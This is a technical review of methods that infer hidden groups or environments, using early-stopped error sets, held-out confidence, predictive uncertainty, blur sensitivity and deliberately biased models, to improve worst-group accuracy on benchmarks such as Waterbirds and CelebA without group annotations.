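# Inferring hidden groups and environments for robust training without annotations

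## Groups, environments and the missing labels

Group inference is a family of machine-learning methods that aim to make classifiers accurate on every group in a dataset when nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Ordinary training aims for a high average score, which a classifier can often reach by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the label in most of the data. It then fails on the examples where the feature does not accompany the label. Most existing remedies require the group of every training example. Since around 2020, researchers have looked for ways to infer the groups algorithmically.

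Much of this work starts from an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting photographed birds out of their original surroundings and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the resulting counts:

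| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a rule uses only the background, and predicts "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors would be all the landbirds on water and all the waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on each of those two groups would be 0%. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so the rule would get exactly half the images right (2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794, by the counts in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024)). The average that Sagawa and colleagues report for Waterbirds would still be 95%, because they weight each group in the test set by its share of the training set. A real neural network has the same weakness to a lesser degree. With default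 settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the network's worst group.

The background is a *shortcut* here: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. Many papers call it a spurious feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study the same failure under different names and seldom cite one another. The bird itself is the *core feature*, the one that the task is meant to depend on and that keeps predicting the label when conditions change. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In a *majority group* the shortcut points to the right label, and in a *minority group* it points to the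 wrong one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on whichever group a model $f$ handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ belongs to group } g\big)$$

This number is 0% for the background rule. A rule that always recognised the bird would score 100% both on average and on the worst group, so the task itself does not require a trade-off between the two.

### Groups and environments

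An *environment* is a subset of the data, often from one source or one set of recording conditions, in which the link between shortcut and label has its own strength. Suppose two photographers supplied the bird pictures, and the background matches the bird in 99% of one collection and 80% of the other. Each collection is an environment, and each contains all four groups. The link can't be measured within a single group, because every picture in a group has the same label and the same background.

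Papers often blur the distinction between groups and environments, and Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) say in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that they use the two words interchangeably. Their Waterbirds example shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Their algorithm sorted the images into two environments, one with mostly matching backgrounds and one with mostly mismatched ones. A perfect sort would put 4,555 images in the first environment and 240 in the second, with two groups in each. The background would then predict the label perfectly in both environments, but in opposite directions, while the bird would predict it the same way in both. Dividing each environment by label would recover the four groups; for example, the landbirds in the mismatched environment are the 184 landbirds on water. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments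 with XRM*, divide environments by label in this way when a training method requires groups.

Hard examples are also not necessarily members of a minority group. A blurred photograph of a sparrow in a forest is hard to classify, but it belongs to the largest group, and its background doesn't explain a model's mistake. Wrong labels cause further confusion, because an example's group depends on its recorded label. If an annotator had recorded a gull on the ocean as a landbird, the picture would count among the landbirds on water, and a model that correctly recognised the gull would lose accuracy on that group. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels, and that they kept the uncorrected version so that their results stay comparable with earlier ones. In a group of 56 images, a single wrong label affects 1.8% of the group. An algorithm that uses only inputs, labels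 and a model's mistakes can easily mistake a hard or mislabelled example for a member of a minority group.

### What the training objectives ask for

Training adjusts the parameters of a model, written $\theta$, so as to make a loss small. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model predicts the label $y$ from the input $x$. The ordinary method, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

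$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Sorting the sum by group shows where the trouble comes from. Let $n_g$ be the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g(\theta)$ the average loss on them. The same objective then reads

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds on land have a weight of 0.730 in this sum, while waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012. A model could therefore misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

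*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) discards the weights and trains on the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Minimizing the loss on the worst group protects the model against any change in the mix of groups, since the loss on a mixture can never exceed the loss on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of high-loss groups during training, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. It therefore requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the trained model is later used on.

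Sagawa and colleagues also found that the group DRO objective alone is not enough. A large network can memorize its whole training set, which brings the loss near zero on every group, so the ERM and group DRO objectives no longer differ. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, both methods with default settings reached nearly perfect training accuracy on all groups but a worst-group test accuracy of only 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents memorization, ERM reached 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. Stopping the training early had a similar effect. The group DRO that later papers treat as the method to match is therefore the strongly regularized version, with settings chosen by looking at worst-group accuracy.

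Invariant learning starts with data divided into environments. It looks for a representation, an internal summary of the input from which the model predicts, and requires that inputs with the same summary have the same distribution of labels in every environment. A summary that includes the background fails this test if 99 of every 100 pictures with a water background are labeled "waterbird" in one environment and 80 of every 100 in another. A summary of the bird alone can pass, but so can a useless summary that maps every picture to the same value, so practical methods also require low loss. Creager and colleagues, who point out this problem, also concede that invariant learners have not consistently beaten ERM in careful comparisons on image classification. That is a reason to judge inferred environments by the final model's accuracy rather than by how convincing they look.

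### The benchmarks

Four more datasets recur throughout this literature. Their shortcuts vary a good deal in strength, and the tidy pattern of Waterbirds is unusual.

In CelebA the task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and the shortcut is gender. LaBonte and colleagues count 24% of the women in the training set as blond, compared with only 2% of the men. Most women in the data are therefore not blond either, so gender shifts the odds but never justifies the answer "blond" by itself. The word "minority" is misleading here because papers use it differently. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) lists non-blond women as a minority group because the shortcut suggests the wrong answer for them, although they are the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 images. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines groups by size, which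 makes non-blond women the majority group. Models actually fail on blond men, a group with 1,387 images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions make up a third of the training pairs but 76% of those in which the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because of how crowd workers produced the data. CivilComments consists of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. The shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation). About 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest. Two versions of this benchmark are in use. One has four groups, based on a single yes-or-no attribute for any identity, and the other has sixteen overlapping groups,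 based on eight identities. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only within a version.

Colored MNIST colours images of handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in the training data. Researchers in invariant learning favour it because it comes with ready-made environments. Creager and colleagues found that a network trained on it with ERM behaves nearly like one that sees only colour.

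Results from Liu and colleagues show the gap that group inference tries to close. They tuned both methods on validation examples with group labels. They scored the methods on CivilComments over the sixteen groups, but the smallest CivilComments group in the table comes from the four-group version.

| Benchmark | Smallest training group | ERM: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
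|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.4% / 67.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity | 92.6% / 57.4% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

The results in the ERM column depend on how ERM was trained. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with default settings and 63.7% after tuning, while Liu and colleagues later got 72.6%. LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.9% by balancing the two classes and adding held-out images to the training data, still without group labels. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the class labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. A new method's gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on which ERM baseline it is compared with, and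 gains from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Inferring the groups first

Most methods that do without group labels work in two stages. They first train a *first-stage model* and use its behaviour to assign each training example to a group or environment. They then train the final model with these assignments in place of true labels.

If the first-stage model were the background rule, its *error set*, the training examples it misclassifies, would be exactly the 240 mismatched images. Dividing both the error set and the remaining images by label would then give the four true groups without any background annotations. But a trained network also learns some features of the bird, so its error set misses some minority-group images and includes some images from other groups. The second stage can run group DRO on the inferred groups or an invariant learner on the inferred environments.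 In Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues take a simpler approach, repeating the error-set examples many times in the training data and otherwise training as usual.

Early evidence suggested that imperfect groups could be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues reran group DRO on CelebA, replacing gender with an attribute for wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for ERM. However, a person chose the lipstick attribute, which is a close proxy for gender.

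Methods differ in how many true group labels they still require, and comparisons between them mean little without this information. The original Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Studies of group inference use it as an *oracle*, a method that is given the true group labels and whose performance is roughly the best one could hope for.

Most inference methods, including Just Train Twice, drop the group labels from the training data but keep them on a validation set, a smaller held-out set used to compare settings such as the length of training. Accuracy on the worst group collapses when one tunes without these labels. A small number may be enough: on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues cut the validation set from 1,199 images to 119 and kept their result, though with only about 60 images worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. But Sagawa and colleagues deliberately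 balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, so it contains 133 waterbirds on land. A random sample of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14, and a single image would change the accuracy on that group by seven points. Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with validation sets as skewed as the training data and found that the scarcity of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable.

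Pezeshki and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this middle position. Anyone who has a small set of examples with group labels can use it to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, which already gives excellent worst-group accuracy, so they have little need to infer groups. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that relying on a labelled validation set defeats the purpose of discovering environments. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), uses no group labels to train or to choose settings. They still use labels for the final evaluation because, like everyone else, they report test accuracy on human-annotated groups. Every published success of group inference on these benchmarks therefore consists of finding a shortcut that somebody already knew about.

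The most obvious reason for missing labels is cost. To label CivilComments by group, someone must check each of its roughly 269,000 training comments for eight identities, which takes more than two million judgements. Privacy is another reason, since a hospital or a bank may have no right to record the religion or ethnicity of the people in its data. Creager and colleagues also observe that even when a dataset includes many attributes, such as the device that took a medical image or the department that ordered it, it is often unclear which of them should define the environments.

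When the obstacle is cost or privacy, an organisation knows which attribute to annotate and could pay or ask permission for a few hundred labels. It cannot do this for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Delzer and Bender describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers specific to each hospital, and an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Nobody would have thought to annotate those features beforehand. Pezeshki and colleagues add that some misleading patterns may be "alien or invisible to humans", and that different models rely on different ones, so even careful human labels can describe the wrong groups for a given model. Annotators cannot label such shortcuts in a validation set any more than in a training set, because they would have to know what to look for.

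## Errors, losses and other training signals as signs of group membership

The mistakes of a first-stage model cost nothing to record, so the simplest way to infer groups starts from its error set. For a first-stage model $\hat f$, this is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

Inferring that a picture belongs to a minority group because the model misclassified it requires three assumptions. First, the model predicts mainly from the shortcut, since otherwise its mistakes have nothing to do with the groups. Second, it has not memorized the exceptions to the shortcut, since it would then make no mistakes on them. Third, it makes few mistakes for other reasons.

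That last premise is hard to satisfy because minority groups are small. The two minority groups of Waterbirds make up 5% of the training images. If a model misclassifies 90% of them and 5% of the other images, its error set contains 216 minority images and 228 majority images, so more than half of the set comes from the majority groups.

### Wrong labels, rare classes and memorized examples

Mislabelled examples break the inference even when the model behaves ideally. If annotators had mislabelled 10% of the Waterbirds training images at random, the pure background rule would misclassify about 456 ordinary images with wrong labels and 216 minority images with correct ones. Two thirds of the error set would then be annotation mistakes. The other 24 minority images would be missing from the error set because their wrong labels match their backgrounds.

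In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) observed that 10% of wrong labels is enough to impair methods that focus on high-loss examples, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that when labels are noisy, Just Train Twice mainly gives extra weight to the wrongly labelled points, which the final model then memorizes.

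A first-stage model that resists label noise doesn't solve the problem. Such a model learns the true pattern despite the wrong labels, so its predictions differ from those labels and the mislabelled examples end up in the error set. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) demonstrates this with RAD, a two-stage method, using a noise-resistant loss to train the first-stage model. The model still picked out the true minority examples at every noise level, but as the noise grew, mislabelled majority examples outnumbered them and worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

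Rare classes cause a different kind of error. Only 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds, so a model may default to "landbird" on unclear images. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on water are overrepresented in the error set, although their background points to the right answer. Their share of the error set is 2.4 times their share of the training data, which works out to about half of the error set. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of the label is the cause. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Including the images therefore helped, even though the error set is meant to identify images whose background misleads the model. Part of the benefit of an error set seems to come from rebalancing the classes, which requires no knowledge of groups.

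A network that has memorized its whole training set, including the mislabelled examples, makes no errors on it, and its loss there is no more useful for inferring groups. Researchers have tried stopping training early, looking at examples the network did not train on, and measuring something other than errors.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, stops early. It has four steps:

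1. Train a first-stage model with ERM for $T$ epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data.
2. Collect its error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

The last two steps amount to minimizing a weighted sum of losses:

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

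JTT reduces to ERM when $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used $T = 60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$. Their figures imply an error set of roughly 257 images, so copies of these images make up about 85% of each epoch of the final training. The share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to about 16%. JTT splits the data into two sets without deciding which group each example belongs to, and any benefit to the final model depends on which examples are in the error set.

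JTT became the standard comparison for later work because of the worst-group accuracies below, all from Liu and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closes.

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO (true groups) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
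| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap on average. The CivilComments figure deserves the least weight, since class balancing alone does about as well there. JTT also lowers average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

The method depends heavily on $T$. Liu and colleagues varied it between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60. After too few epochs the network has learned little and its mistakes are spread over all groups, while after too many it has memorized the exceptions. The method therefore assumes that there is an interval in which the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions, and $T$ must fall within it.

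The number of epochs that works well on one dataset doesn't predict what will work on another. Liu and colleagues used the group-labelled validation sets to choose 60 epochs for Waterbirds, two for MultiNLI and CivilComments, and one for CelebA. Dataset size explains only part of this variation, since 60 epochs on Waterbirds take about 4,500 model updates and one epoch on CelebA takes about 1,270. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that, even with clean labels, the high-loss examples depend on the model and the course of its training, so different training procedures select different examples.

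### CVaR DRO and the fixed error set

An older idea does without a first-stage model. *CVaR DRO* trains on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. The name refers to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance of the average loss in the worst cases. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the method minimizes

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{where } \sum_i q_i = 1 \text{ and } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

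The cap on each weight $q_i$ prevents all the weight from going to a single example. The maximum is reached when the weight is spread evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss, so the objective equals their average loss.

This gives a guarantee about groups that nobody has identified. For any group with at least $\alpha n$ members, spreading the weight evenly over the group respects the cap, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the maximum that training minimizes. If that maximum is low, every such group has a low average loss. But the guarantee also covers every other subset of that size, including one made up of the blurred and mislabelled pictures, so training has to reduce the loss on those too.

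In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. Except on CelebA, these accuracies were at most about three points higher than ERM's. The set of highest-loss examples also changed a lot during training. On Waterbirds, the share of this set made up of waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. At some points CVaR DRO upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best setting of $\alpha$ matched the size of the smallest group, but the selected set contained only 13% of the blond men.

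Liu and colleagues tested whether the constant updating was the cause by making JTT more like CVaR DRO. They trained the first-stage model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final model's current mistakes. They retuned all settings for each $K$.

| Error set replaced | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every 10 epochs | 77.1% | 89.2% |
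| every 20 epochs | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| every 30 epochs | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| every 50 epochs | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Models with frequent updates scored about ten points or more below the 86.7% of ordinary JTT. Updates every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm, so the evidence counts only against frequent updates, and it comes from a single dataset. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the final model soon learns the examples with extra weight and stops misclassifying them. Those examples would then lose their extra weight at the next update, and the model would drift back to the shortcut. A biased model's mistakes are informative about groups, but the final model becomes less biased as it trains, so its mistakes become less informative.

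### Confidence on held-out examples

An error set treats a near miss and a confident mistake alike. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) replaces this yes-or-no label with a continuous weight and also avoids the problem of memorization. Its method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until the network fits that data completely, with no special stopping point. The network can't have memorized the remaining 20%, because it hasn't seen those images, so it still does worse on the ones from minority groups.

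Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label of held-out example $i$. AFR gives the example the weight

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose label the network considers impossible weighs about 81 times as much as an image of the same class whose label it considers certain. Qiu and colleagues then retrain only the last layer of the network on the weighted examples, with a penalty that keeps it near its old values. Earlier work had shown that the other layers of an ordinary network already represent the core features well enough, so the last layer only has to learn to use them.

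On Waterbirds, the weights come close to balancing the groups. At $\gamma = 4.4$, waterbirds on land receive 31% of the total weight instead of 1%, and landbirds on land 23% instead of 73%. But that 31% falls on only about 11 images, a fifth of the 56 that show waterbirds on land. Retraining just one layer presumably helps, because it has far fewer parameters to overfit with.

AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MultiNLI, somewhat above JTT on each. On CivilComments it reached 68.7%, slightly below JTT. On average, AFR added 6% to the training time of ERM, while JTT added 205%. Some of the gain on Waterbirds again comes from balancing the classes rather than from inferring groups. At $\gamma = 0$ the weights only balance the classes, and Qiu and colleagues still observed a clear improvement over ERM, which they attribute to the smallest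 group belonging to the rarer class.

On CelebA, AFR raises the weight of the two groups that the network predicts worst, blond women and blond men. But there are many more blond women, so they receive most of the extra weight, and no value of $\gamma$ brought the groups close to balance. Retraining the last layer on the same images with weights computed from the true groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, so the features were good enough and the problem was the weights.

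Qiu and colleagues then asked whether a better formula would help. They trained a neural network to turn the first-stage predictions and the class label into weights that balance the groups as well as possible, using the true groups as a guide. It failed to balance the groups in CelebA, and the function it learned looked much like their own exponential. If a blond man and a blond woman receive the same prediction, any function of the prediction and the label gives them the same weight. The result is strong evidence, though not proof, that a better formula would not help, and it applies to JTT as much as to AFR. An inference method that separates these groups has to use other information, such as the network's internal representation of the image.

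### Uncertainty instead of loss

A wrong label lowers $\hat p_i$ just as membership in a minority group does, so AFR gives mislabelled images high weights too. Oh and colleagues look for a signal that ignores the recorded label. They use the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities $p_k$ for the classes $k$:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain the model is and does not depend on the example's label. A mislabeled landbird on land produces a large loss, but the model's prediction is confident, so a method that selects uncertain examples does not select it. A waterbird on land gives conflicting evidence, so a model that uses both the bird and the background should be uncertain.

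Oh and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with a linear model, two classes, and a large number of two-valued features that each correlate with the class. Most of the examples with the highest entropy have features that give little support to their true class. Wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among the examples with the highest loss.

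Neural networks do not meet the conditions of this argument on their own. A network that memorizes wrong labels becomes uncertain about those examples while learning them, and ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. Oh and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters, as their first-stage model, and train it with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfidence. Their method did better than JTT and other baselines under label noise, though Jo and colleagues note that it tends to be weaker when the labels are clean.

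The background rule produces a perfect error set, but it confidently labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, so its entropy on that image is low. Errors are most informative when the first-stage model uses only the shortcut, but for uncertainty to be useful, the model must also have learned some of the core feature.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, combine uncertainty with errors. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and they define the uncertainty as

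$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k(x) + 1)}$$

With two classes, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when the total evidence is 8. They then retrain the last layer on a separate calibration set, giving correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified examples a weight of $u$. They choose their settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels.

Worst-group accuracy is high, at 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments, but it is less clear that uncertainty is responsible. Ye and colleagues describe their formula as giving more weight to misclassified examples, but $u$ never exceeds 1, so the published formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one. It gives the least weight to confident mistakes, which are the typical sign of a minority example in JTT.

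The calibration set could explain the Waterbirds result more simply. It is half of the validation set, in which backgrounds are balanced. Ye and colleagues also sample the two classes equally, so their last layer trains on nearly balanced groups even without group inference. Accuracy rose from 83.0% with a tenth of the validation set to 92.2% with half of it. The CelebA result, 2.4 points above AFR, is better evidence because only 6% of the blond people in that validation set are men, about the same as in training.

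The CivilComments result is probably not comparable with those of JTT and AFR. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on examples with true group labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% in Qiu and colleagues' comparison and 81.8% in Ye and colleagues'. This difference suggests that the two comparisons mix the two versions of the benchmark.

### Sensitivity to blur after convergence

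Memorized examples may be detectable even after a network fits its training data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, examines how such a network fits them. A single rule about backgrounds covers thousands of majority images. The exceptions don't follow that rule, so the network has to rely on details of each picture, and such a fit should be easier to disturb.

Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether the network's predicted class changes. The Gaussian blur has a kernel of 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, which destroys fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes. The procedure runs the network twice on each image and doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch or a threshold. Kumar divides each class by whether the prediction changes, which gives four inferred groups, and then retrains the network, sampling the groups equally.

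| True group in Waterbirds | Training images | Flagged by the blur test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flags minority images about ten times as often as majority images. Its recall over the two minority groups is 70.4%, or 169 of 240 images. Its precision is only 36.6%, because the majority groups are so large that flagging even a small share of their images adds 293 false alarms. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups in the same way. Kumar argues that false alarms do little damage, since giving extra weight to an image the model already handles does less harm than neglecting a minority image.

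These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not try other kernel sizes or run published methods under the same conditions. The ERM baseline of 57.3% is also well below Liu and colleagues' 72.6%, which leaves more room for improvement. Sampling the four inferred groups equally raises the share of waterbirds in the training images from 23% to 50%, and Kumar reports no run that balances the classes alone. It is therefore unknown how much of the 23.5-point gain comes from the blur test.

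The blur test also relies on the shortcut surviving the blur. This holds in Waterbirds, where a forest stays green and a lake stays blue when the details disappear. If the shortcut were a small copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph, blurring would erase the tag, and the predictions most likely to change would be those for the majority. Mislabelled images are another problem, which Kumar does not test. A network can only fit them one at a time, so by Kumar's account of memorization the blur test should flag them too.

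## Training a first-stage model to be biased on purpose

Most of the methods above use an ordinarily trained first-stage model, which often classifies too many minority examples correctly to separate the groups well. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ERM reaches a worst-group test accuracy of about 62% on Waterbirds, so it would classify roughly half of the minority images correctly. If it gets 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land right, a method that divides each class by whether the model was right puts those 28 images with the 1,057 waterbirds on water, where they make up 2.6% of the inferred group. Group DRO uses only the average loss of each group, and the 28 images have almost no influence on that average.

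The ideal first-stage model for inferring groups would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. JTT's early stopping comes close to this only if training stops at the right time. Pezeshki and colleagues show that an earlier error-based method reaches 79% on Waterbirds with the best stopping point and 68% without it. Deliberate bias instead changes the first-stage model's loss, labels, outputs or inputs so that the model relies on the shortcut even after long training.

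### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks side by side: a biased one, $f_B$, and the final one, $f_D$. They had observed that when a shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, a network fits the examples that agree with the shortcut early and the exceptions later. They designed the biased network's loss to widen this gap.

The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, $\text{CE} = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The biased network minimizes the *generalized cross-entropy* instead:

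$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how each example changes the parameters:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p_y^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\left(-\frac{1}{p_y}\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial \theta}\right) = p_y^{\,q}\;\frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

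The new loss therefore multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{\,q}$. As $q$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0.7$, the value Nam and colleagues use, an image whose label has a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while an image at 0.1 keeps 20% and one at 0.01 keeps 4%.

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to badly predicted examples. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the recorded class has size $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that class, so an image with $p_y = 0.1$ has nine times the influence of one with $p_y = 0.9$. Under the generalized loss it has only about twice the influence (0.18 against 0.093), and an image with $p_y = 0.01$ has less than half (0.039). Once the network predicts the majority images a little better than the exceptions, the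 generalized loss reinforces that difference.

The final network trains on the ordinary cross-entropy, but with a weight on each example that Nam and colleagues call its *relative difficulty*:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Take two pictures of waterbirds, one on water and one on land, and suppose the final network gives the right label a probability of 0.7 on both, a loss of 0.36. The biased network gives the right label 0.95 on the first picture, a loss of 0.05, and 0.05 on the second, a loss of 3.00. The weights are

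$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.36} \approx 0.13 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3.00}{3.00 + 0.36} \approx 0.89$$

The waterbird on land therefore counts about seven times as much. A blurred picture that is equally hard for both networks gets a weight of 0.5, so this score is better than an error set at separating images that are hard for both networks from those that are hard only for the biased one.

Nam and colleagues update both networks on every small batch of training data, so the example weights change throughout training. JTT fixes its error set once, before the final model starts training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats both methods as ways of forcing a final model to differ from a biased one. Training both networks together removes the need to choose when to record the mistakes, but it doesn't produce a list of groups that a person could inspect or that group DRO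 could use.

Frequent updates hurt JTT, possibly because examples lose their extra weight once the final model has learned them. Relative difficulty avoids this problem. If the probability that the final network gives the correct label for the waterbird on land rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the picture's weight rises from 0.89 to 0.98, because the biased network still gets it wrong.

Wrong labels remain a problem. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced the loss to keep networks from fitting mislabelled examples, so the biased network leaves those unfitted along with the exceptions to the shortcut. A mislabelled image has a weight near 0.5 while both networks give its label a low probability, and the weight climbs towards 1 if the final network memorizes the label.

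Nam and colleagues tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours. They measured accuracy on a test set in which every digit appears equally often in every colour:

| Training images whose colour matches the digit | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO (true groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
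| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

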